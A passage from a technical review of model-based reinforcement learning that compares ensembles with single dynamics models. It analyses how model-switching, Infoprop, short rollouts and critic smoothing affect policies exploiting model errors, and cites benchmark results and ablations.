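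| PETS | The improvement from one probabilistic network to five, which one reviewer considered clear on only one of four tasks. It includes any benefit from having five times as many weights. | The improvement from predicting a variance, which appears with a single network, and the improvement from CEM, which appears with no learned model at all. |
| MB-MPO | The improvement from adding members on half-cheetah, which diminishes as the ensemble grows. It includes the benefit of having more policies to collect data. | The stability over 1,000 steps and the advantage over ME-TRPO, since both sides of these comparisons use an ensemble. The 11–12% gain from adapted policies requires several models but comes from better data. |

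## Does switching models at every step express uncertainty or only add noise?

ME-TRPO draws a new ensemble member at every step of an imagined rollout, although the true dynamics stay the same. The objection is that this replaces uncertainty about one fixed set of dynamics with a series of small independent shocks, so the rollouts simulate a world that keeps changing at random rather than an unchanging world that the agent doesn't fully know.

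### A constant drift

Suppose the members of a large ensemble agree about everything except a constant drift. Each member predicts that the body slides slightly forwards or backwards at every step, always by the same amount, and across the ensemble these amounts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. After $n$ steps, the standard deviation of the final position is

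$$n\sigma\ \text{ if each rollout keeps its member},\qquad \sqrt{n}\,\sigma\ \text{ if every step redraws it.}$$

After 25 steps, the spread is 2.5 if each rollout keeps the same model and 0.5 if it switches models at every step, as in PETS's TS1, because switching makes the drifts partly cancel. The ratio between the two spreads grows with rollout length and reaches 14 at 200 steps, the length of ME-TRPO's Swimmer rollouts.

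Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, raise the same objection to the usual way of predicting several steps ahead with a Gaussian process. They simulated 20,000 trajectories from each of several simple systems, including

$$x_{k+1}=0.95\,x_k+\theta+w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is ordinary noise and $\theta$ is an unknown offset. In one version $\theta$ stays constant, and in another the simulation redraws it at every step. The two versions look identical one step at a time, but the constant offset spreads the trajectories much further. (In the long run, $\theta$ alone contributes a standard deviation of 20 times its own if it is constant and about 3.2 times if it is redrawn.) Hewing and colleagues warn that underestimating the spread could cause failures in safety-critical applications.

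When the dynamics include an unknown multiplier, switching models at every step can hide instability as well as the size of the spread. Suppose half the members multiply the state by 1.05 at each step and the other half by 0.85. If each rollout keeps one member, half the rollouts grow by a factor of 3.4 in 25 steps. If rollouts switch members at random at each step, a typical one shrinks to about a quarter of its starting size, which mostly hides the instability that half the ensemble predicts.

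Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, say that earlier work was incorrect to treat successive predicted states as independent. With a Gaussian process, though, the correct calculation has to condition each prediction on everything already sampled in that rollout, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem for long horizons. With an ensemble, a program can keep the same member for a whole rollout without extra computation, so ME-TRPO's switching is a choice that saves no computation.

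Gal and colleagues had already made this complaint about PILCO. Their replacement samples one set of network weights for each particle and keeps it for the whole rollout. But at every step it also fits a normal distribution to all the particles and redraws their positions from it. They found this fitting crucial. It penalises policies that make the particles split into separate groups, which often happens shortly before a loss of control. It also partly undoes the effect of keeping the weights fixed. In the drift example, a particle whose weights predict forward drift no longer starts each step from a position further forward, so the spread after 25 steps falls back to 0.5.

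### What happened when the 2018 papers compared the options

Kurutach and colleagues tested six ways of producing the next imagined state, with five members and the rest of ME-TRPO unchanged.

| Source of the next state | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A member redrawn at every step | The most robust across tasks |
| A draw from a normal distribution fitted to the five predictions | Recommended, along with redrawing, as a way to avoid overfitting |
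| The mean of the predictions | Did not prevent overfitting |
| The median of the predictions | Did not prevent overfitting |
| One member for the whole rollout | Left room to overfit to one or more members |
| A single model throughout | The comparison case |

Performance on half-cheetah fell in the later rounds of training when the ensemble used the mean or median of its members' predictions. Kurutach and colleagues conclude that a policy needs an estimate of model uncertainty to avoid overfitting. But keeping one member per rollout did worse than switching, even though it expresses that uncertainty more faithfully. The two recommended methods both add fresh randomness at every step, in proportion to how much the members disagree.

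The failure of the mean is informative too. Let $f_k$ be member $k$'s prediction, $\bar f$ the mean prediction and $y$ the true next state. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_k\|f_k-y\|^2=\|\bar f-y\|^2+\frac1K\sum_k\|f_k-\bar f\|^2$$

A randomly drawn member has a higher squared error on average than the ensemble's mean prediction, and the difference equals the variance of the members' predictions. ME-TRPO still trained better policies by switching between members than by using their mean, so more accurate one-step predictions can't explain the benefit of switching.

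These results come from one algorithm, and they measure returns in the real environment rather than how much the models overrated each policy. The instability of MB-MPO without adaptation is only weak support, because that version used the same ensemble member throughout each rollout but also lacked ME-TRPO's vote.

In PETS, the method of propagating predictions mattered less than the type of model. Chua and colleagues found that moment matching, which resembles the fitting step that Gal and colleagues found crucial, was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah. When they added noise to the cart-pole's actions, with a standard deviation of 10% of the permitted range, the methods that propagated uncertainty in some form were generally the ones that earned consistent rewards.

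Several things could explain the difference between the two papers, but no experiment separates them. Errors have less time to build up in a 30-step plan than in a rollout of 100 or 200 steps, and PETS starts each new plan from a true state. Its networks also predict a variance, so its rollouts contain some noise even if each particle keeps the same ensemble member. ME-TRPO's networks are deterministic, so without switching, the only randomness within a rollout comes from the policy's actions.

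### How a poor statement of belief can obstruct exploitation

An agent may need its imagined rollouts to show accurately what might happen, given what it doesn't know, or to provide a training environment in which model errors are hard to exploit. Per-step sampling can meet the second need well even when it meets the first badly. This is an inference from the drift example, which neither paper tested.

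Suppose a plan would really end at position 0, and the reward function gives a reward only for ending more than 2 units ahead. If each rollout keeps the same ensemble member throughout, the final position has a standard deviation of 2.5, so 21% of rollouts receive the reward. These successes are false, but frequent enough for an optimiser to find and build on. If rollouts switch members at every step, the standard deviation is 0.5 and only about one rollout in 30,000 succeeds, so the optimiser gets almost no signal in favour of the plan.

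If the reward is replaced with a cliff edge in the same place, and the true drift is unknown but follows the same distribution as the members' drifts, the plan has a 21% chance of ending in a fall. Rollouts that each keep one member show this risk, while switching members at every step hides it almost completely. Switching therefore suppresses both false successes and real dangers when they depend on a persistent error. This may not have mattered much in MuJoCo, where a fall only lowers the reward and supplies data for the next round, but it would matter on a physical robot.

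The advantage disappears if the reward is simply the distance travelled, since both ways of sampling then give the same average.

Switching could also help ME-TRPO by giving its policy practice at recovering from random shocks during a rollout. A policy that can recover relies less on any exact sequence of predictions. A PETS plan fixes its actions in advance and can't learn to recover in this way, which may be part of why the sampling method made less difference for PETS.

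### Noise without an ensemble

If fresh randomness makes exploitation harder, a single model with enough noise should also be harder to exploit. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) provides early evidence from a scenario in the video game Doom, and later work tested random noise directly as a substitute for an ensemble. In the Doom scenario, monsters shoot fireballs from across a room, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

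They recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. The prediction was a mixture of normal distributions, which can represent distinct outcomes such as a monster firing or not firing. An evolutionary search, run entirely inside the learned game, then adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller to keep the agent alive as long as possible.

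In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the predictive network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

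Their remedy was a temperature setting that controls how randomly the program samples from the predicted distribution. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each setting. The real scores come from 100 games:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
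| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were slightly worse than random, despite nearly perfect imagined scores. *World Models* gives a simpler explanation than extreme exploitation for the lowest setting. At a temperature of 0.10, the network can't switch to the outcome in which fireballs form, so the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, and the controller has nothing to exploit or learn.

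The step from a temperature of 1.00 to 1.15 is better evidence, because the imagined score fell by 227 while the real score rose by 224. With 100 games per setting, the standard error of each real average is a little over 50, so luck in the test games probably doesn't explain the rise. A second training run might still have come out differently. At 1.30, the real score fell. Ha and Schmidhuber say that too much noise makes the learned game too hard for the agent to learn anything, and that the temperature therefore needs tuning.

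A temperature above 1 makes the game more random than the model predicts, whether or not data are scarce. It doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data, yet it seems to have reduced exploitation. ME-TRPO's success with switching is therefore weak evidence that its ensemble measured that uncertainty. Switching does have one advantage over raising the temperature, because it adds little noise where the ensemble members agree. How much this helps depends on whether they disagree where their predictions are unreliable.

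### Infoprop: taking the ensemble's noise out again

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) say in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that sampling a member at each step gives too much spread, because it adds variance that the environment doesn't have. This is the opposite of the objection from Hewing and colleagues, who say that independent draws give too little.

Both can be right, because they compare the spread with different things. If the environment in the drift example has no randomness, every real run of the same plan ends in the same place, so the real spread is 0. A spread of 0.5 is then too small to represent the agent's uncertainty, which should be 2.5, but too large to match the environment. Keeping one member per rollout would satisfy Hewing and colleagues but match the environment less closely.

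Frauenknecht and colleagues want imagined data that resemble real data, since a policy will learn from them. Their method, Infoprop, uses an ensemble of probabilistic networks. At each step it combines the members' predictions into one mean $m$, giving more weight to members that predict less noise, and one noise variance $v$. It measures disagreement as the variance $u$ of the members' means around $m$. Then it draws a next state $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen member, as per-step sampling does, but treats this draw as a distorted observation of what the environment would have done. For a single state variable, the corrected next state is

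$$s=m+K(\hat s-m)+\varepsilon,\qquad K=\frac{v}{v+u},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with variance $(1-K)v$. This is the update rule of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements.

Take $v=0.05$ and $u=0.10$, so that $K=1/3$. If the sampled state is 0.6 above the mean, the correction moves it to 0.2 above the mean and adds noise with variance 0.033. Over many draws, the corrected states have a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.15 under ordinary per-step sampling, because the correction removes the 0.10 that came from disagreement between the models.

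The correction assumes that the members' combined mean is unbiased wherever the method uses the model, so it does not correct errors that the members share. In environments with almost no randomness, $v$ and $K$ both approach zero, and the rollout follows the members' combined prediction. Kurutach and colleagues found that following the mean did not prevent overfitting. Infoprop's protection against exploitation in these environments therefore has to come mainly from its other component, a rule for ending rollouts early.

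That rule uses the uncertainty that remains after the correction, which Infoprop measures as entropy in bits. If the members agree exactly, $K=1$ and no uncertainty remains. A rollout stops if the entropy of any state variable at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on the recorded transitions. It also stops if the running total for any variable exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, so many slightly uncertain steps can also end a rollout. MACURA, an earlier method from the same group, stops rollouts based only on single-step disagreement.

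The entropy has a weakness as an alarm. The remaining variance is

$$(1-K)v=\frac{uv}{u+v},$$

which can never exceed $v$. With $v=0.05$, raising $u$ from 0.10 to 10 only raises the remaining variance from 0.033 to just under 0.05. If the members predict little noise in an unfamiliar state, even enormous disagreement may not end the rollout.

In a one-dimensional random walk, rollouts with ordinary per-step sampling soon spread much further than the real ones, while Infoprop's stayed close to the real distribution and were only slightly more random. On the hopper, 20-step Infoprop rollouts were also much more consistent with the real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues used Infoprop to train policies on four MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds per task and rollouts of up to 100 steps. The policies matched or beat MACURA's and clearly beat those of MBPO, an earlier method that trains on short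 rollouts with per-step sampling. Infoprop's rollouts were much longer than either method's on every task except the ant.

The comparison with MBPO doesn't show that removing the ensemble's noise caused the improvement, because the new method also stops rollouts adaptively and explores with a different kind of noise. MACURA is more similar to the new method, and the gain in returns over it was smaller.

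On the humanoid, training became unstable towards the end. The drops in performance coincided with spikes in the loss of the critic, the network that estimates future reward for the policy. The imagined data still matched the real data at that point, so bad rollouts were apparently not the cause. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the critic overfitted and lost some of its ability to learn. The instability started earlier with more updates per real step, which fits that explanation.

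They looked for the same effect on the hopper by varying the single-step limit. A limit at the 97th percentile gave the most accurate imagined data but unstable returns, while a looser limit at the 99.99th percentile gave a steadier learning curve than the usual 99th. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, to the policy and the critic made training stable even at the 97th percentile. More accurate imagined data did not improve training unless the policy and critic were regularised in some other way.

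Noise from sampling ensemble members may have supplied that regularisation in earlier methods. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) similarly proposes that varied samples from an ensemble smooth the critic's estimates. The hopper runs don't test this directly, because Infoprop removed the ensemble's noise in all of them and only the strictness of the stopping rule changed. A strict rule also discards rollouts in less familiar states, so the critic may have done worse because of the narrower range of data rather than the missing noise.

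## Later comparisons of ensembles with single models

If sampling from an ensemble helps mainly by adding noise or smoothing a critic, a single network with suitable training might do as well. The 2018 ablations couldn't test this properly because many changed several components at once. Since then, other groups have run all three methods on the same tasks, varied the number of networks under fixed conditions, and built agents that use only one network.

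### The three methods on common tasks

Wang and colleagues ran 11 model-based and four model-free algorithms on 18 tasks, with four random seeds each. They searched for good settings for each algorithm separately and allowed 200,000 real time steps per run. Most of their swimming and running tasks last the standard 1,000 steps. The table gives some of the average scores:

| Task | Random actions | ME-TRPO | PETS | MB-MPO | SAC | CEM with the true simulator |
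|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −10 | 336 | 306 | 269 | 310 | 336 |
| Half-cheetah | −288 | 2,284 | 2,795 | 3,639 | 4,001 | 14,777 |
| Hopper | −2,573 | 1,273 | 1,125 | 333 | 726 | 3,232 |
| Walker | −2,457 | −1,609 | 260 | −1,546 | −416 | 7,720 |
| Ant | 474 | 282 | 1,166 | 706 | 507 | 12,115 |

On Swimmer, ME-TRPO did as well as a planner that used the true simulator. On the other tasks, all three methods fell far short of that planner, and on the ant ME-TRPO scored lower than random actions. (The half-cheetah average in the last column is unreliable, because its standard deviation over the four seeds is almost as large as the average itself.)

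Wang and colleagues also ranked the ten algorithms that learn a model, averaging each one's rank over the 18 tasks. PETS tied for first with an average of 4.0, while MB-MPO averaged 4.7 and ME-TRPO 5.7. Random shooting with a single deterministic network averaged 5.2, ahead of ME-TRPO, so using an ensemble did not guarantee a good result.

Increasing the real data from 200,000 steps to a million raised the PETS score on half-cheetah only from 2,795 to 2,876, while SAC reached 6,096. On the hopper, all three ensemble methods had lower average scores at a million steps than at 200,000, though results varied widely across seeds. Wang and colleagues call this the dynamics bottleneck. They suggest that prediction errors accumulate in unfamiliar states, and that the policy and the model can get stuck together at a poor level. Persistent exploitation would produce much the same results, but they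 did not check for it by comparing predicted with real returns.

Noise also affected the methods differently. On half-cheetah, observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut ME-TRPO's score by 82%, compared with 33% for PETS and 35% for MB-MPO. The same amount of noise in the actions cut the scores by 42%, 13% and 7%, respectively. Wang and colleagues credit replanning for the robustness of PETS. All three methods use ensembles, so having several networks can't explain the difference.

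### One network or an ensemble in the same planner

The benchmark also tests the ensemble more directly. Wang and colleagues ran random shooting with a single deterministic network and with the PETS ensemble, and they describe the two versions as identical except for the model. The ensemble scored higher on all seven swimming and running tasks in which a fall doesn't end the run, including the ant, where it scored 1,852 against 536. The single network scored higher on five of the six simplest tasks and on all five tasks in which a fall ends the run.

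Wang and colleagues conclude from the harder tasks that modelling uncertainty is crucial for this kind of planner. However, they ran the version of PETS that uses the ensemble's average prediction and ignores the spread, so another explanation is possible.

A version that uses only the ensemble's average prediction reportedly performed about as well as the versions that propagate uncertainty, so the ensemble may have helped only by making the average prediction more accurate. This version also took about 5 hours per run on half-cheetah, compared with 68 hours for distribution sampling.

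Another result suggests that the model was not the only difference. Wang and colleagues also ran random shooting with the true simulator, and it scored 816 on half-cheetah, compared with 967 with the PETS ensemble. It also scored lower with the simulator on the hopper, the walker and both versions of the swimmer. A perfect model has no errors to exploit, so the ensemble version must have gained from something else on these tasks. One possible explanation is the planning horizon, since they searched a different range of horizons for PETS.

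### Changing only the number of networks

A cleaner test trains every model on the same data, so that an ensemble cannot gain by collecting better data. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) recorded 500 episodes per task from a model-free agent at five stages of its training. They fitted different models to these recordings and tested each with the same CEM planner. For ensembles, the planner used the same member throughout each rollout and averaged the rewards over members.

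For deterministic networks, the size of the ensemble clearly mattered on only one task, swinging a ball into a cup, where the reward doubled. On the other tasks the reward rose by up to 20%, which made little visible difference to the behaviour. Probabilistic networks gained more, and an ensemble of them did significantly better than a single one on every task in this comparison except cart-pole. Going beyond five members added little for either type of network, as the theory predicts when members share some of their errors. Kurutach and colleagues, however, had seen improvement up to 20 members.

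The two kinds of network also differed in their training, which may explain why the deterministic ones needed an ensemble less. Lutter and colleagues trained them with a multi-step loss. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

$$\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left\|s_{t+i}-\hat s_{t+i}\right\|^2$$

where the network predicts each $\hat s_{t+i}$ from its own previous prediction, starting from the true state $s_t$. Training therefore penalises errors that build up over $H$ steps. Values of $H$ between 3 and 5 worked best. With this loss, deterministic ensembles matched or beat probabilistic ones. With the ordinary one-step loss they did worse, as Chua and colleagues had found. The advantage of probabilistic networks in the PETS ablation may therefore depend partly on how the deterministic networks were trained.

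Lutter and colleagues also measured exploitation directly, by comparing the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but often did with learned models, especially where two moving bodies touch. In the ball-and-cup task, it tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup, although the same models predicted collisions between ball and cup in ordinary rollouts. With the simulated humanoid, it overestimated the reward at almost every step and found a plan in which the body floats in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation.

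This is stronger evidence than a low final score because it shows the planner finding specific errors that the ensemble left in place. But it doesn't show how much exploitation the ensemble removed, because it compares learned models with the true simulator rather than one network with five. The test was also harsh because the data was fixed. The 2018 methods would have collected data from the first failed attempt to push the ball through the cup and used it to correct the model.

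Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021), in *Which Model to Trust*, let the agent collect its own data. They compared several types of model on six tasks, using random shooting and five random seeds. An ensemble of five deterministic networks scored higher than a single network on all six tasks. The gap was large on an inverted pendulum (−81 against −280) and small on a reaching task (−34.1 against −35.2). On half-cheetah the scores were −71 and −80. A negative total on that task means that the penalty for effort outweighed any forward progress, so the planner had not managed to make the cheetah run with either model.

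Differences in exploration confound the comparison. Now and then, the agent with the single network took a random action, whereas the agent with the ensemble took the action on which its members disagreed most. Some of the ensemble's advantage may come from the data collected this way. But this exploration was not enough by itself. A second type of ensemble, which keeps each network's weights close to a different random starting point, explored the same way and did not do substantially better than the single network.

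The best model on five of the six tasks was a single network with dropout. Arcieri and colleagues ran it 20 times per prediction with different units switched off, so one set of weights served as an ensemble. On half-cheetah and the hopper, this network had three layers of 1,024 units, while each ensemble member had three layers of 250. It therefore had over three times as many connections between hidden layers as all five members together. It also predicted a variance, which the ensemble did not. The result shows that a single trained network can beat five small ones, but not which of these differences was responsible.

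### How much depends on the settings

Differences between models can be hard to separate from differences in tuning. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) let a program choose settings such as the planning horizon and the learning rate, with PETS as the test case. Some of their search methods kept the settings fixed throughout training, while others changed them during training.

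Settings found by the automatic search did significantly better than those chosen by human experts, and changing the settings during training improved the results further. One plausible reason is that a model trained on little data is reliable for only a few steps, so the best horizon may change during training. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues also report that the settings affected how stable training was.

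This makes small gaps between published methods hard to interpret. If the same ensemble can do much better or worse depending on its horizon, a single network with well-chosen settings could outperform an ensemble with poor ones. The most informative comparisons tune both methods equally or show a large difference.

### MBPO: never straying far from real states

An agent can also limit exploitation by keeping its model rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses seven probabilistic networks and draws a new one at each simulated step. Its rollouts are far shorter than those of ME-TRPO. After every real step, MBPO picks 400 recorded states at random and simulates the current policy from each. Rollouts last one step on half-cheetah, while on the ant and the humanoid they grow from one step to 25 during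 training.

SAC then trains the policy on these simulated transitions, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step. SAC also trains a critic to estimate the reward beyond the end of a rollout, so the program doesn't have to simulate a whole run.

Janner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the policy's real return. Their final version simplifies to

$$\eta\ \ge\ \eta_{\text{branch}}-2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

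Here $\eta$ is the real return, $\eta_{\text{branch}}$ is the return estimated with rollouts of $k$ steps, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and $\epsilon_m$ measures the model's error in the states the current policy visits. The first term in the bracket accounts for starting from states that an older policy reached, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second term accounts for model errors and grows with rollout length.

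Adding a step improves the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_m$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half as large as the policy change, and 11 steps if it is 90% as large. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the bound is best when the model isn't used. These lengths are only illustrative, since the bound assumes the worst case, but they show why the right length depends on the model's accuracy.

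Using short rollouts, MBPO performed as well on the ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On the hopper, one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of the best schedule, while 200-step rollouts did worse and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation. On the hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated highly with its returns in the real environment. Across the tasks, the model tended to predict lower returns than the policy earned, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. They attribute this to the short rollouts, but every run also used the ensemble. Their ablations varied rollout length and how the agent used the model, but not the number of networks.

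Short rollouts don't remove the problem entirely. The critic learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate for the predicted next state. An error in one prediction can therefore spread to other value estimates over many updates, even when every rollout is one step long.

### Smoothing the critic instead of adding networks

*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, the most direct challenge to ensembles, examines whether short rollouts can replace them. It reports runs of MBPO on the humanoid task with four types of model: one deterministic network, one probabilistic network, seven deterministic networks and seven probabilistic networks. All rollouts lasted one step, and the results are averages over eight random seeds. The seven probabilistic networks did much better than the other types, so short rollouts alone were not enough on this task.

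The probabilistic ensemble nevertheless had about the same average squared prediction error as the single deterministic network. The paper cites this as evidence that accuracy doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. However, it measures the error of sampled predictions, which includes the members' disagreement and their predicted noise, so the ensemble's mean prediction could still have been more accurate than the single network's.

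What did differ was the effect of the errors on the critic. Let $V(s)$ be the critic's estimate of the future reward from state $s$, $s'$ the real next state and $\hat s'$ a predicted one. The value-aware model error is

$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'}\big[V(\hat s')\big]\Big)^2\right]$$

Value-aware error measures how far a wrong prediction shifts the target that the critic learns from. If a prediction is off by 0.1 and the value changes by 10 per unit of distance, the estimate is off by 1. If the value changes by 100 per unit, the estimate is off by 10. The value function's steepest rate of change is its Lipschitz constant. Critics trained with the probabilistic ensemble had a much smaller Lipschitz constant and a much smaller value-aware error than those trained with the single deterministic network.

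The paper's hypothesis is that the ensemble smooths the critic. Each time the program revisits a state, it draws a different member and different noise, so the critic learns from an average over many nearby next states. This averaging flattens sharp features of the value function much more than broad ones. Averaging a ripple $\sin(\omega x)$ over normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies its height by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, a broad ripple with $\omega=5$ keeps 88% of its height, while a sharp one with $\omega=30$ keeps about 1%.

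Too much smoothing is also harmful because the critic can no longer represent real differences between states. In an experiment on an inverted pendulum, performance was best when the limit on the Lipschitz constant was between 1,000 and 4,000. With a limit of 100, the critic fitted its targets badly, and with higher limits, the value-aware error grew.

If the hypothesis is right, smoothing the critic directly should make the ensemble unnecessary. The paper tests two ways of doing this with a single deterministic network. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of the critic can stretch its input, which smooths the critic everywhere. The other method, robust regularisation, adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

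$$\lambda\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\big(Q(\tilde s,\tilde a)-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tilde a$ is the policy's action for the altered state. The program searches within a distance $\epsilon=0.1$ for the change of state that alters the estimate most, and penalises the resulting change in the estimate with weight $\lambda$. This smooths the critic only around the states in the training data.

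A single deterministic network with robust regularisation matched or beat the seven-member probabilistic ensemble on all five MuJoCo tasks. On the humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% of the real data. Spectral normalisation helped on the hopper and half-cheetah but made little difference on the walker, the ant and the humanoid.

The saving in computation was smaller than one might expect from replacing seven networks with one. These are the training times for 200,000 real steps:

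| Model | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| One deterministic network | 29.6 hours | 34.0 hours |
| The same with robust regularisation | 45.4 hours | 48.3 hours |
| The same with spectral normalisation | 54.2 hours | 57.1 hours |
| Seven probabilistic networks | 60.0 hours | 62.3 hours |

Training one network instead of an ensemble saved time, but searching for the worst change of state took up about half of that saving. Robust regularisation therefore took 22–24% less time than the ensemble.

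Another control shows that the kind of smoothing matters. On the walker, the paper replaced the worst-case change of state with a random change of limited size. This reduced the value-aware error somewhat, but the agent did slightly better than with the plain single network and far worse than with the worst-case change.

That result is some evidence against the view that an ensemble helps merely by adding noise. If any noise would do, random changes should have recovered much of the ensemble's advantage. But an ensemble's noise is larger where its members disagree and in the directions in which they disagree, and the random changes in the control had neither property. The control also added noise to the critic's penalty rather than to the model's predictions, so it did not test noisy rollouts.

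The experiments show that an agent of this type can do without an ensemble. They also link the benefit of regularisation to learned models, since adding the same regularisation to SAC without a model improved performance only slightly. It is less clear whether the ensemble helps by smoothing the critic, because two methods can improve the same agent for different reasons. No run combined robust regularisation with the ensemble. If the ensemble works only by smoothing the critic, adding it to a regularised agent should help little.

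The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to the ensemble. The paper tuned $\lambda$ for its own method and fixed all rollouts at one step, whereas Janner and colleagues had used up to 15 steps on the hopper and 25 on the ant and humanoid. Longer rollouts would have given a single network's errors more time to accumulate.

Above all, the hypothesis can't explain the results of 2018. PETS has no critic, and neither ME-TRPO nor MB-MPO trains a critic on that critic's own estimates for predicted states, so their ensembles can't have contributed the smoothing described here.

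### Agents with a single dynamics model

Agents that rely on a single dynamics model need another way to limit the effect of its errors. SVG, the older method from the ME-TRPO comparison, learns along trajectories from the real environment and uses its model mainly for derivatives, so prediction errors do not accumulate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, SVG scored higher than PETS, ME-TRPO and MB-MPO on all five tasks in which a fall ends the run. On the humanoid version, it scored 812, while none of the other three scored above 111. But such tasks were difficult even for planners that used the true simulator, so model errors were not the only obstacle.

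Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), from 2018, is closer to ME-TRPO. It also trains a policy with TRPO on imagined rollouts, but fits its model with a multi-step loss like the one Lutter and colleagues later tested. Its theory guarantees improvement only while the policy stays near a reference policy, for which the model is reliable. SLBO tied with PETS for the best average rank in the benchmark, and after a million steps on the hopper it scored 2,963, compared with 948 for ME-TRPO. These scores are little evidence of how well SLBO works with a single model, because Wang and colleagues tried between one and 20 networks for it and recommend five.

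The Dreamer agents are the best-known single-model agents. One recurrent network compresses the agent's observations into a compact state and predicts how that state will change. A policy and a critic then learn from imagined rollouts of about 15 steps that start from states the agent has reached. Part of the compact state is random, so rollouts vary even with one model. Lutter and colleagues' own models all failed on the humanoid, and the only learned model they knew of that could simulate it stably over long stretches was DreamerV2's. They point out that this model used much more data, kept learning from new experience and was recurrent.

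DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, keeps this basic design and uses the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, trains its policy inside a model learned from recorded play of the video game Minecraft. It adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to one that imitates the recorded players, and therefore close to the behaviour the model was trained on.

TD-MPC2, from 2023, plans with a single dynamics model, but only three steps ahead, and uses a value estimate for returns beyond that. It trains an ensemble of five value networks and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates as the training target, which counteracts overestimation.

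These agents show that a single dynamics model can work well when rollouts are short and new data keep arriving, or when the policy stays near familiar behaviour. Their results don't rule out a benefit from using an ensemble of dynamics models. The ablations of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 test other components, such as the training losses and the number of value networks.

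## Measurements of whether disagreement tracks model error

Unlike a single deterministic network, an ensemble has members whose disagreement about each prediction can be measured. Several later methods treat this disagreement as a measure of model uncertainty. How well that works depends on how closely the disagreement tracks the models' actual errors.

### What a reliable warning requires

For a given state and action, let $u$ be the ensemble's disagreement and $e$ the distance between its average prediction and the true next state. Disagreement captures epistemic uncertainty if $u$ is high where $e$ is high and shrinks as data accumulate there. It protects against exploitation only if both conditions also hold in the states that a policy or planner steers toward.

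How closely disagreement $u$ must match model error depends on how it is used. A rule that ends a rollout once $u$ passes a threshold only needs $u$ to rank predictions roughly by error. A penalty subtracted from the reward also needs $u$ to be the right size. If $u$ were always a tenth of the error, the two would be perfectly correlated, but a penalty equal to $u$ would be ten times too small.

Disagreement is least reliable on the states an optimiser seeks out, because optimisation tends to select errors that the members share. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans and the model greatly overrates 100 of them. The members disagree strongly about 90 of those 100, which triggers a warning, and about none of the other plans. On a random sample of plans, disagreement catches about 90% of the errors, and about 99.9% of the plans without a warning are sound. But a planner that rejects every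 plan with a warning, and then picks the highest predicted return, will pick one of the ten overrated plans on which the members agree.

The 2018 methods don't reject plans in this way, so they select less strongly for errors the models share. ME-TRPO's switching between models still favours these errors until new real data correct them.

In MuJoCo, an experimenter could directly measure how much policy optimisation weakens the correlation between ensemble disagreement and model error. They would run the optimised policy in the model, set the simulator to each imagined state, apply the same action and compare the true next state with the prediction. They would then correlate these errors with the ensemble's disagreement, do the same for recorded transitions and compare the two correlations.

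Low error on held-out data can't replace this test. As Lutter and colleagues added steps to their multi-step loss, held-out error kept falling, but beyond a certain number of steps the planner earned less reward on two of the tasks.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In Bayesian statistics, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions under the posterior distribution

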